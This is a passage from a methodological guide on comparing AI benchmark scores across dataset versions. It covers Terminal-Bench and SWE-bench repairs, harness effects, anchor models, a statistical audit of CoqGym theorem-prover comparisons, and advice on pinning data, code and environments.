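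Such drift can also raise scores. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 task *overfull-hbox*, a broken installation left the scoring program without the data it needed to detect wrong answers. Agents passed the task in 53.3% of attempts before the repair and 36.7% afterwards.

Storing a copy of every outside file prevents drift, but some tasks need a live connection to a public website or service. For those tasks, the evaluator should run all the models within a short period. Running the known correct solution first will often show whether the task still works.

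### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found the faulty tasks by combining bug reports from users, records of earlier attempts and reviews by AI auditors, and human maintainers made the final decisions. In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve had drifted, and eight had problems with their environment, such as too little time or memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

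The effect on individual tasks ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. The table shows the share of successful attempts across all the agents in the experiment for the five tasks that improved most and two that became harder:

| Task | Fault | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Instructions and tests differ | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions and tests differ; environment | 5.0% | 69.2% |
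| polyglot-rust-c | Instructions and tests differ | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests differ | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions and tests differ; environment | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| query-optimize | Instructions and tests differ; environment | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Drift | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The success rate rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Averaged over the benchmark's 89 tasks, these changes raise the score by 4.2 points, of which the five most improved tasks contribute 3.4. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Almost all the published rates are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 attempts per task, so a few lucky attempts would move a rate by several points.

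Whether scores go up also depends on how the maintainers repair a task. The company Z.ai had earlier released its own corrected copy of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because more detailed instructions can reveal part of the answer. Both methods make the task fair, but they produce versions that differ in difficulty, so a score on "the corrected benchmark" is ambiguous unless the version is named.

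Release notes are not always precise enough to explain a change. For *query-optimize*, Terminal-Bench's release note describes tests that expected a different database language from the one in the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues instead describe a test that required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instructions. The note also lists nine tasks with drifted dependencies instead of 12. An evaluator who needs to know why a task's score changed should compare the task's files in the two versions.

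### Why the ranking mostly survives

Across the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran on both versions, scores rose by as much as 12 points, while the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958. The rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. If $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moves and $a$ is the number of agents, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{a(a^2-1)}.$$

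The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Buchanan and colleagues resampled tasks and found a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. No agent moved by more than three places.

Snorkel AI's page lists the individual scores of 14 agents, including these eight. Terminus 2 is Terminal-Bench's own basic harness, and most of the other harnesses come from the companies that make the models.

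| Model | Harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 76.0% | 77.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 73.3% | 79.1% | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 63.0% | 70.7% | +7.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex CLI | 57.8% | 66.1% | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus 2 | 55.1% | 54.8% | −0.3 |
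| GPT-5.4 mini | Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 |

Let $\Delta_A$ be the change in agent A's score from the old version to the new one, and $\Delta_B$ the change in agent B's. If A led by $L$ points on the old version, its lead on the new version is

$$L + \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

When both agents are scored on the new version, any change they share cancels out of the lead. But comparing A's score on the new version with B's score on the old one gives an apparent lead of $L + \Delta_A$, which includes the whole change in A's score.

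Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on both versions of the dataset, by 5.0 points on version 2.0 and by 0.6 points on version 2.1. Comparing Opus's score on version 2.1 (70.1%) with Gemini's on version 2.0 (63.0%) would wrongly put Opus ahead by 7.1 points.

Two agents swap places when the trailing agent's score change exceeds the leader's by more than the lead. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.7 points on version 2.0, but gained 4.5 points less and fell to second place. The 14 agents form 91 pairs, of which 11 changed order. All 11 were among the 35 pairs less than 8 points apart on version 2.0.

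The rank correlation is high partly because the agents differ widely in ability. The standard deviation of the 14 scores on version 2.0 is 10.3 points, while the standard deviation of the score changes is 3.9 points. Among agents that all score between 80% and 85%, the same repairs would change the order much more. Readers usually care most about the top few places on a leaderboard, where scores are often close together.

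Some of the reshuffling would have occurred without any repairs, because each agent made new attempts on each version. If every score had a run-to-run standard error of 1.5 points, this alone would give the changes a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.9 points, which suggests that the repairs helped some agents more than others. One reason is that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were rated hard, so weak agents that rarely solve hard tasks gained little from the repairs. The two agents that scored below 40% on version 2.0 both lost points.

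### The separate effect of the harness

Changing the harness can shift scores more than a new release does. On version 2.1, the same OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 points lower with Terminus 2 than with Codex CLI. The shift of up to 12 points came from a different comparison, so the two figures should not be added or interchanged.

Most of the harness effect came from the time limit. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended because time ran out, so Buchanan and colleagues repeated the test with up to 32 times as much time per task. The gap of about 20 points between the two harnesses closed for GPT-5.4, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from about 30 points to 5. Terminus 2 was mainly slower, so it would do much better without a deadline than its score on the standard leaderboard suggests.

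A new release can still change which harness scores higher. Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code on version 2.0, but 6.3 points lower on version 2.1. Some changes in a release can also affect certain harnesses more than others. Version 2.1 extended the time limit for four tasks, and Z.ai installed a program whose absence had crashed Claude Code, a repair that would not help an agent that never uses the program. Z.ai reports that its changes to the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

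As on Terminal-Bench, the harness affects scores on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5.4 models also scored higher in Codex CLI than in a harness that offers only a command line.

### SWE-bench Verified: new runs and old faults

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have changed a great deal even though the published list of tasks stayed the same. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own harness for the benchmark, the software environments and the limit on how much text a model can read and write, and called the new version 2.0.0. The changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when key models were rerun. Epoch AI's default chart now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. Because Epoch AI made the three changes together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

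Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. It calculated that this would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these 16 would score 100% instead of 96.8%. The true effect is probably much smaller, because at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16. Developers of AI models have left out different tasks, so published scores may be out of 477, 489 or 500.

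Eleven days after Epoch AI's upgrade, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the tasks themselves. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions, for example because a function had a different name.
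- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description had not mentioned.
- In 5.1%, there were other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, not to the whole benchmark, because it chose ones that were difficult for a strong model. It corresponds to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, which is more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%.

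Some models can get past this limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a specific parameter name that the description did not give, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the name from the release notes of a later version of the software. Correcting this task would help a model that was not trained on those notes, but it would not raise GPT-5.2's score, because GPT-5.2 already passes. A new release can therefore reduce the lead of a model that has memorised more of the benchmark.

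OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores rather than repair the tasks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Morph, a company that tracks SWE-bench Pro's leaderboards, lists a second version of that benchmark, released in September 2026, with 642 checked tasks.

### Cleaner test sets in drug discovery

For benchmarks that store only data and labels, researchers can simulate a new release by rescoring old predictions. Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) examined 51 drug-discovery datasets in *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*. Molecules shared by the training and test data were common, and some datasets gave the same molecule contradictory labels. The dataset with the most overlap had a contamination rate of 4.95%.

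For 28 of the datasets, Schuh and colleagues kept every model's predictions fixed and changed only which test molecules counted towards the score. They first used only "clean" molecules, which had no detected faults and no close relatives in the training data. The original leader remained first in 23 of the 28 datasets. As with Terminal-Bench, removing faulty items usually didn't change the leader.

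The original leader was more likely to lose first place when the test set had a larger share of problematic molecules. When test sets had more contradictory labels than the original, it came first less than half the time in 12 of the 14 datasets where this test was possible. When 75% of the test molecules were identical or very similar to training molecules, it came first less than half the time in 20 of 28 datasets.

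Randomly chosen test sets of the same size also changed the leader often, so part of this instability is unrelated to data quality. Similar molecules are not necessarily a fault, because a chemist who wants to improve a known drug needs predictions for close relatives of known molecules. Likewise, the developer of an existing project may want a model that has trained on that project. An evaluator should therefore correct contradictory labels but decide whether to keep similar molecules according to the intended use.

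Old predictions can be rescored only if they are still available, and rerunning an old model often fails. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models from the leaderboards of Therapeutics Data Commons, one of the collections in the 51-dataset audit. Although each leaderboard has one fixed test set, only three models passed every check and reproduced their published results. The others failed because of missing code, software that would not run or flaws in the method.

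### Using anchor models

An anchor model is a model that an evaluator runs unchanged on two dataset versions to measure how far the version itself moves scores. GPT-4 played this part in WorkBench. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose several anchors, with low, middle and high scores and from different developers. Prefer models whose weights are available for download, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only as a service.
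2. Fix the harness, time limits and model settings. Run every anchor on both versions at about the same time, with several attempts per task. A published score is not a substitute for the run on the old version. If Styles and Miller had used the published 43%, they would have attributed 14 points to the corrections instead of 8.
3. Calculate each anchor's change from the old version to the new one. Then calculate the change separately for tasks that are identical in both versions. If scores also moved on those tasks by more than chance would explain, the harness or an outside dependency has probably changed as well.
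4. Report the average change and the change for every anchor. If the release removed or added tasks, also report scores on the tasks that both versions share.

With $a$ anchors, an average change of $\bar\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between their changes, a rough 95% range for the change in another model's score is

$$\bar\Delta \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{a}},$$

where $t$ comes from the t distribution with $a-1$ degrees of freedom. For the 14 agents on Terminal-Bench, $\bar\Delta$ is 4.8 points, $s$ is 3.9 and $t$ is 2.16. The range runs from −3.9 to 13.4 points. A model that scored 60% on version 2.0 could therefore score anywhere from about 56% to 73% on version 2.1. Even this range is optimistic, because several of the 14 agents use the same model or harness.

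More anchors would hardly narrow the range. They would help estimate the average change more precisely, but the change would still differ between models. Using a single anchor is worse because it does not reveal that difference at all. An evaluator who used only Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would add 12.1 points to every old score, while one who used the same model in Terminus 2 would add 0.9.

A formula that also takes the old score into account does little better. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of their 19 agents, in which the version 2.1 score is 1.04 times the version 2.0 score, plus 2.1 points. The line predicts 62.4% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which is 7.7 points too low, and 81.1% for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, which is 3.8 points too high. Evaluators can therefore use anchors to show that two versions are too different to compare directly, but not to convert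 one model's score reliably. To compare an old model with a new one to within a few points, an evaluator has to run both on the same version.

Comparing a learning algorithm's scores across releases requires training it with the same procedure on each one, because a new release can change the training data as well as the test data. Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* for Tox21, a dataset from a 2015 competition to predict whether molecules are toxic. When the MoleculeNet collection adopted Tox21, it left out the original test molecules, merged repeated measurements and introduced new splits. Some later copies also filled in missing labels as "not toxic".

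Ebner and colleagues trained a random forest with the same settings on the original data and on three MoleculeNet splits. They tested each of the three MoleculeNet models on its own test set and on the original test set. The models' scores differed substantially on their own test sets, but the differences largely disappeared on the original test set, so the choice of test molecules had caused most of the variation. The model trained on the original data did better than all three on the original test set, so the changes to the training data also had an effect.

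They then tested newer methods on the original test set. The winner of the 2015 competition still ranks among the best. Nobody could see this from scores on altered copies of the dataset.

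## A worked audit: learned theorem provers compared on CoqGym

One group of papers on automated theorem proving has several of the problems described so far. The papers start from the same cross-project split, but some changed the test set, and some tools ran on newer software than others. The tools date from 2019 to 2024, so their success rates do not show what AI provers can do in 2026. The comparisons are worth auditing because the tools' developers published enough detail for a reader to recalculate many of them.

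### Coq, CoqGym and the tools

Coq is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user states a theorem and enters commands called tactics, for example to simplify a formula or to start a proof by induction. After each tactic, Coq either reports an error or lists what is left to prove. The proof is complete when nothing is left. Programmers also use Coq to prove that software meets its specification.

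*Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduced CoqGym, a dataset of 70,856 human-written proofs from 123 Coq projects, with one cross-project split. The paper also introduced ASTactic, a neural network that predicts the next tactic from what remains to be proved. A search program tries the network's 20 best suggestions at each step, backtracks when it gets stuck, and stops after 300 tactics or ten minutes. ASTactic proved 12.2% of the test theorems. Coq checks every proof, so a wrong proof cannot count as a success.

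Several later tools started from this design. TacTok (2020) also reads the part of the proof already written. *Passport* (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022) adds the names of variables, functions and theorems to the input. *Diversity-Driven Automated Formal Verification* (First and Brun) combines 62 differently trained models into a tool called Diva. Proverbot9001, developed separately, predicts a tactic, then its arguments. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2024) keeps Proverbot9001's way of predicting tactics and guides the search with a learned estimate of how many steps remain.

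### Step 1: Check the test set

A reader should first check that the scores are shares of the same set of theorems. These papers use at least three test sets under the name CoqGym:

| Test theorems | Projects | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 13,137 | 27 | ASTactic, as first published |
| 10,782 | 26 | TacTok, Passport, Diva |
| 12,161 | 26 | QEDCartographer |

The drop from 13,137 to 10,782 test theorems comes from leaving out one project, coq-library-undecidability. TacTok's developers excluded it because internal Coq errors kept them from reproducing ASTactic's results on it, and First and Brun excluded it too. The remaining 10,782 test theorems and the 57,719 training theorems add up to the 68,501 that several of the papers state.

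Later papers count 57,719 training proofs, which combines Yang and Deng's 43,844 training proofs with the 13,875 they used for validation. This leaves no separate projects for choosing settings. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues write that for some of Passport's settings, they chose the ones that worked best on their "evaluation suite". If that means the 26 test projects, as it appears to, Passport's score is somewhat too high.

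QEDCartographer's 12,161 theorems are the 10,782 plus 1,379 that the older tools' software could not parse, which the paper counts as failures for those tools. It is unclear whether the 1,379 were part of the original 13,137. If they were, coq-library-undecidability contains 976 theorems, but by First and Brun's account it contains 2,355. Their account is more plausible because Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers*, ran the older tools on all 27 projects and again had 13,137 theorems, so the software could evidently handle that many. The 1,379 are probably additional theorems that ASTactic was never tested on.

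Changing the denominator changes a score even if the number of proofs stays the same. QEDCartographer proved 2,445 theorems, which is 22.7% of 10,782 and 20.1% of 12,161. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report 21.4%, which implies a total of about 11,400.

Diva ranks above Proverbot9001 when both scores use the same denominator, although it needs 62 models to do so. The listed scores put Proverbot9001 ahead, at 19.8% to Diva's 19.2%. Diva's score is 2,338 theorems out of 12,161. The overlap with QEDCartographer implies that Proverbot9001 proved 2,261 theorems within the same limit on search steps, which is 19.8% of about 11,400 but only 18.6% of 12,161.

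### Step 2: Check the versions

Even if two papers test the same projects, they may not test the same theorems under the same conditions. A new release of a project can add or reword theorems, and a new release of Coq can change what its tactics do.

Proverbot9001's *Comparison to other projects* graphs its results next to those of ASTactic and TacTok. According to the accompanying note, Proverbot9001 ran on its own infrastructure instead of the extracted CoqGym data, and only on projects that supported Coq 8.10, 8.11 or 8.12. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the original CoqGym environment with Coq 8.9.0.

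The project list on the Proverbot9001 website shows further differences. It marks eight projects "git", which suggests that their code came directly from their repositories. It also lists coquelicot, the second-largest project in TacTok's test set, as "updated". Proverbot9001 ran on coq-library-undecidability, which TacTok had left out, but failed on coqrel, which TacTok had included.

That one failure matters even though coqrel has only 256 theorems, because TacTok proved 183 of them and ASTactic proved 184. Without coqrel, TacTok's score falls from 12.9% to 11.4% and ASTactic's from 12.3% to 10.8%. If only one of two tools is tested on coqrel, the comparison can be off by more than a percentage point. If neither is tested on it, TacTok's lead over ASTactic hardly changes, going from 0.61 to 0.64 points.

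In *Graph2Tac*, Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024) tested their tools on their own selection of Coq projects, which shared only seven test projects with CoqGym. They dropped one project that had completely changed between versions.

Their tools also had access to different information. Graph2Tac computes a representation of each new definition and theorem in the test project. A simpler tool in the same paper, a nearest-neighbour search, looks up recent proofs, including those from the test project. That suits someone halfway through a project who wants help with the next theorem. CoqGym's split tests models trained only on other projects, so the two evaluations measure different things even where they share a project.

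Zhang and colleagues show how many theorems a comparison can lose when every tool must be scored on the same test set. They wanted to compare six tools: ASTactic, Passport, Proverbot9001, PALM (which has ChatGPT write a whole proof and then repairs it), and TacTok's two component models, Tac and Tok. Neither Proverbot9001 nor PALM could run in the original environment. Proverbot9001's developers supplied results for 11,998 theorems on a newer version of Coq, and PALM's results covered 26 projects. All six tools had results for only 8,879 theorems in 24 projects, about two-thirds of the original test set.

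This common set compares the tools on the same theorems, but they still ran on different versions of Coq. Running an anchor model on both versions would show how much the version affects the scores. ASTactic would be a good choice if someone could adapt it to a newer Coq.

### Step 3: Size the gain

On the same 10,782 theorems, TacTok proved 1,388 (12.9%) and ASTactic proved 1,322 (12.3%), a difference of 66 theorems, or 0.61 percentage points. For comparison, Yang and Deng found that ASTactic's score fell by 0.5 percentage points when the search considered 25 suggestions per step instead of 20.

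The simplest calculation treats the scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of theorems:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.129 \times 0.871 + 0.123 \times 0.877}{10{,}782}} = 0.0045$$

The standard error is 0.45 points, so the lead is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. But both tools attempted the same theorems, which calls for a paired interval. TacTok proved 264 theorems that ASTactic did not, and ASTactic proved 198 that TacTok did not. Only these 462 theorems affect the lead. The paired standard error is therefore

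$$\frac{\sqrt{264 + 198 - 66^2/10{,}782}}{10{,}782} = 0.0020,$$

or 0.20 points, and the lead is now about three standard errors.

This still treats theorems from one project as independent. TacTok's developers published results for each project, so a reader can calculate the effect of clustering directly instead of assuming a design effect. Let $d_j$ be TacTok's lead in project $j$, counted in theorems, $m_j$ the number of theorems in the project, and $\bar{D}$ the overall lead per theorem, 66/10,782. If the lead were spread evenly, project $j$ would contribute $\bar{D}m_j$. The standard error depends on how far the projects depart from that:

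$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(d_j - \bar{D}m_j)^2}$$

These are some of the 26 projects:

| Project | Theorems | TacTok | ASTactic | Lead | Lead if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verdi-raft | 2,127 | 121 | 117 | +4 | +13.0 |
| UnifySL | 968 | 180 | 189 | −9 | +5.9 |
| tree-automata | 828 | 111 | 96 | +15 | +5.1 |
| goedel | 606 | 67 | 53 | +14 | +3.7 |
| PolTac | 363 | 112 | 118 | −6 | +2.2 |

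Over all 26 projects, the squared departures add up to 761. The standard error is $\sqrt{(26/25) \times 761}/10{,}782$, or 0.26 points. With 25 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval uses 2.06 standard errors instead of 1.96:

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.45 points | −0.3 to 1.5 points |
| Paired | 0.20 points | 0.2 to 1.0 points |
| Paired and clustered by project | 0.26 points | 0.1 to 1.1 points |

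Clustering by project makes the paired interval only moderately wider, because the same projects are hard for both tools, but it has a much larger effect on a single score. TacTok's success rate is 6% on verdi-raft and 78% on a project called demos, so the standard error of its overall score is 2.5 points when clustered by project, compared with 0.3 by the binomial formula. For new projects of the same kind, TacTok's 12.9% therefore has a margin of about 5 points either way, but its lead over ASTactic is known to within about half a point.

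TacTok did better in 17 projects, worse in five and the same in four, so its lead does not depend on a single project. A sign test on the 22 projects with a difference gives p = 0.02. However, nearly half of the 66 theorems come from two projects, tree-automata and goedel.

Scores also vary by chance when a model is retrained. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained one version of Passport 20 times with the same code and data, and it proved between 1,256 and 1,294 theorems. That range of 38 suggests a standard deviation of about 10 theorems for one model and 14 for the difference between two models. If TacTok and ASTactic vary by similar amounts, retraining alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 66, although the lower end of the interval is already close to zero.

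### Two models against one

TacTok probably proves slightly more theorems than ASTactic on these projects. Its developers' results do not support their stronger claim that reading the partial proof makes a prover more effective.

TacTok consists of two models. Tac takes as input the names of the tactics used so far, and Tok takes nearly everything in the partial proof. Tac proved 1,108 theorems and Tok proved 1,166, both well below ASTactic's 1,322. TacTok is ahead of ASTactic only because it counts a theorem as proved if either model proves it.

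Two other experiments gave similar results. When Zhang and colleagues ran the tools on all 27 projects, ASTactic proved 1,595 theorems, Tok 1,407 and Tac 1,343. In the Passport experiments, the percentages and gains imply about 1,050 theorems for a retrained model similar to ASTactic, and about 970 and 960 for retrained versions of Tac and Tok. In all three experiments, the individual models that read the partial proof scored no higher than the one that did not.

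A fair test would also give ASTactic a second model, which would have to prove 66 theorems that the first one missed. The 20 retrained copies of Passport proved an average of 1,279 theorems each and 1,564 between them, so retraining alone added 285 theorems to an average copy's total over 19 further copies. On average, each further copy adds no more than the one before, so the first of the 19 added between 15 and 285. A second copy of ASTactic might therefore close the gap, but this range is too wide to tell.

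The same problem affects added value, which several of these papers report. It is the number of theorems that tool A proves and tool B does not, divided by the number that B proves. TacTok's added value over ASTactic is 264/1,322, or 20%, but ASTactic's over TacTok is 198/1,388, or 14%. The measure ignores theorems that only B proves, so even a retrained copy of the same model would usually have some added value. It is useful to someone who plans to run both tools, but it does not show which is better.

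### Large gains that hold up

Diva proved all the theorems that TacTok proved and 950 more, for a total of 2,338 and a lead of 8.8 points. The paired standard error of that lead is about 0.3 points. It would be only 2.1 points even if clustering multiplied the variance by 59, as it does for TacTok's own score, so the gain is real. But Diva uses 62 models and TacTok uses two, so the gain shows the value of many different attempts rather than the strength of any one model.

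First and Brun also have evidence that it matters how the models differ. Together, seven models trained with different learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the network) proved 1,730 theorems, compared with 1,232 for ten models that differed only in the order of their training data. Training more copies would therefore not explain the whole gain.

CoqHammer, which passes theorems to conventional automated provers, proved 2,865 of the 10,782 theorems. It beat TacTok by 13.7 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points after clustering by project, and was ahead in 23 of the 26 projects. One exception is coqrel, where TacTok proved 183 theorems and CoqHammer proved 128. A user with a project like coqrel could reasonably prefer TacTok despite its lower overall score.

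QEDCartographer's advantage over Proverbot9001 also holds up. Both used the same kind of tactic predictor and the same limit on search steps. QEDCartographer proved 271 theorems that Proverbot9001 did not, and failed to prove 87 that Proverbot9001 did. The difference of 184 theorems is almost ten paired standard errors, so clustering would have to multiply the variance by more than 20 to make the difference statistically insignificant. In the comparison of TacTok with ASTactic, clustering multiplied the variance by 1.7.

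The size of the gain is less clear than its direction. The overlap gives an increase of 8%, but Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report 186 more theorems (11%) in one place and 226 more (9%) in another.

Smaller gains can also be convincing if the experiment changes only one thing. Zhang and colleagues kept four trained models fixed and changed the order in which the search tried their suggestions, so that it favoured sequences of tactics common in human proofs. All four models improved:

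| Model | Theorems before | Newly proved | Lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 1,595 | 240 | 150 | 90 |
| Tac | 1,343 | 327 | 164 | 163 |
| Tok | 1,407 | 329 | 199 | 130 |
| Passport | 1,430 | 246 | 172 | 74 |

Passport has the smallest net gain, but it is still 3.6 paired standard errors. Multiplying the variance by 1.7 to account for clustering would reduce that to 2.8. Retraining cannot explain these gains because the models stayed the same. But the four results are not independent, since all the models attempted the same theorems.

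### Passport and the baseline that changed

The abstract of *Passport* states that the tool proves 29% more theorems than the best of three existing tools. The best of the three was ASTactic, but Sanchez-Stern and colleagues could not replicate its original results. They instead trained an "ASTactic-like" model with smaller internal representations, and adding names increased the number of theorems it proved by 304.

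The results do not support the claim that Passport clearly beats ASTactic. If 304 more theorems is a 29% increase, the baseline proved about 1,050 theorems and this version of Passport about 1,350. The published ASTactic had proved 1,322 of the same 10,782 theorems, so Passport's lead is only about 30, a difference that retraining can produce. In Zhang and colleagues' re-run on all 27 projects, ASTactic proved 165 more theorems than Passport.

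Names still seem to help a model of this kind, even though the resulting tool is not clearly better than the original ASTactic. With the same training set-up, adding names let the three retrained models prove 304, 136 and 318 more theorems. These gains are all much larger than the range of 38 theorems from retraining. Choosing settings on the test projects may have inflated the gains, but probably not by enough to explain all of them.

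### Comparisons that need a new run

Proverbot9001's lead over TacTok is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Proverbot9001 proved 2,261 theorems in the QEDCartographer experiments, 873 more than TacTok. Some of the 2,261 may be among the 1,379 theorems that TacTok's software could not parse. The lead would disappear on the shared theorems if Proverbot9001 had proved 873 of those 1,379, or 63%, compared with its 19% overall. That is unlikely, but the totals do not rule it out or show how much the newer version of Coq contributed.

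*Replication package for "TacTok"* (2020) contains TacTok's results and the scripts to process them. Anyone with Proverbot9001's per-theorem results could therefore compare the two tools on only the theorems they share. Separating the effect of the Coq version would still require running one of the tools on both versions.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues report that Graph2Tac and the nearest-neighbour search each proved at least 1.48 times as many theorems as any other general-purpose prover they compared, including ASTactic, TacTok and Passport. For those three, the ratio cannot be interpreted as a difference in model quality because of the few shared projects, the different versions and the access to new material from the test project.

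The comparisons within one test set are much more informative. Letting the nearest-neighbour search use recent proofs raised its success rate from 15.0% to 25.8%. Training Graph2Tac to represent new definitions raised its rate from 17.4% to 26.1%. Gains this large on the same theorems are strong evidence that information from the current project helps. Measuring Graph2Tac's lead over ASTactic would require running both on the same release of the same projects, with and without that information.

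## What to record and report

The CoqGym papers gave a benchmark name and a count of theorems, so the auditors had to infer from the totals which theorems each tool had attempted. Version pinning prevents this problem. The evaluator records exact identifiers for the data, split, code and environment, and anyone repeating the experiment uses the same ones.

### What to pin

| Item to record | Exact form | Typical symptom if it is missing |
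|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Revision hash | The number of items differs, or a few items have different answers |
| Split | File listing the items in each part | All scores move, and nobody can pair results item by item |
| Harness | Commit hash | Some models time out or give unreadable answers more often than before |
| Environment | Image digest | Even the known correct solutions fail on some tasks |
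| Metric | Scoring code, threshold and averaging rule | The same stored answers get a different score |
| Model | Exact release, provider, prompt and settings | One model's score changes while the others stay the same |
| Runs | Seeds and number of runs | Nobody can tell whether a gap is larger than chance |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so any change to the contents changes the hash. Git, which most projects use to store their code, gives every saved state a hash. Maintainers often add a readable tag such as "v1.0", but they can later move or delete it. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, compared archived copies of public code repositories and found 10.2 million moves and deletions of tags since 2016. These affected only 0.41% of the repositories they could check, and most were deletions, which at least cause an error message.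 But 68% of the 626,000 moves changed the files behind the tag, so anyone who downloaded the same tag again would have received different code without a warning.

The same problem affects environment images, which are packaged copies of an operating system and its libraries. *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the environment of a paper from June 2015. The paper's recipe named a base image with a version number, but by 2020 that name pointed to an image created in October 2018. A digest, the hash of a finished image, would have identified the original. The agent platform *OpenHands* (2024) gives each image a readable tag that moves to the latest build and a second tag calculated from the source files. The second tag is safer, but a digest is safer still, because two builds from the same source files can download different library versions.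 The evaluator should also archive the image, since a digest cannot recover an image that is no longer available.

A file listing the items in each split is a more reliable record than a random seed, because the seed reproduces the shuffle only if the items are in the same order and the software generates random numbers in the same way.

A model's name is often not enough either. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can find similar texts. Some of these models expect the word "query:" or "passage:" before each text. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) reports that one family of models scored well below its published results until the harness could add such prefixes. If a model is available only as an online service, users also have to trust the provider to keep serving the same model under the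 same name.

If evaluators cannot record a setting, they can at least keep the affected results separate. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules. Three of the models ran through a subscription product that might have added its own prompt or used different reasoning settings. Epstein lists these three in a separate block and advises against treating them as part of the same cohort as the other 25.

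### How benchmarks number their versions

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has based its version numbers on what evaluators need to do with old results. In a version number x.y.z, a change in x means evaluators must rerun the agents, because the tasks, prompts, tools or time limits have changed. A change in y means only the scoring has changed, so they can regrade stored work. A change in z means they can reuse the old scores.

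An error in AusClinBench shows the difference between regrading and rerunning. The answer key for a question about rheumatic fever came from a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer. Epstein corrected the key and regraded the stored answers, which moved every model's score by 0.7 points up or down. But each model had also answered the question a second time with the outdated rule included in the prompt. Regrading could not fix those answers, so Epstein lists them as unmeasured until someone reruns the models.

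Under Terminal-Bench's current rule, version 2.1 would have needed a new first version number because it extended some time limits. The rule also allows old scores to be reused after a moving dependency is pinned. That is risky if the dependency had already changed a task's difficulty between two old runs, as happened with *overfull-hbox*. Recording the date of each run would help readers spot such cases.

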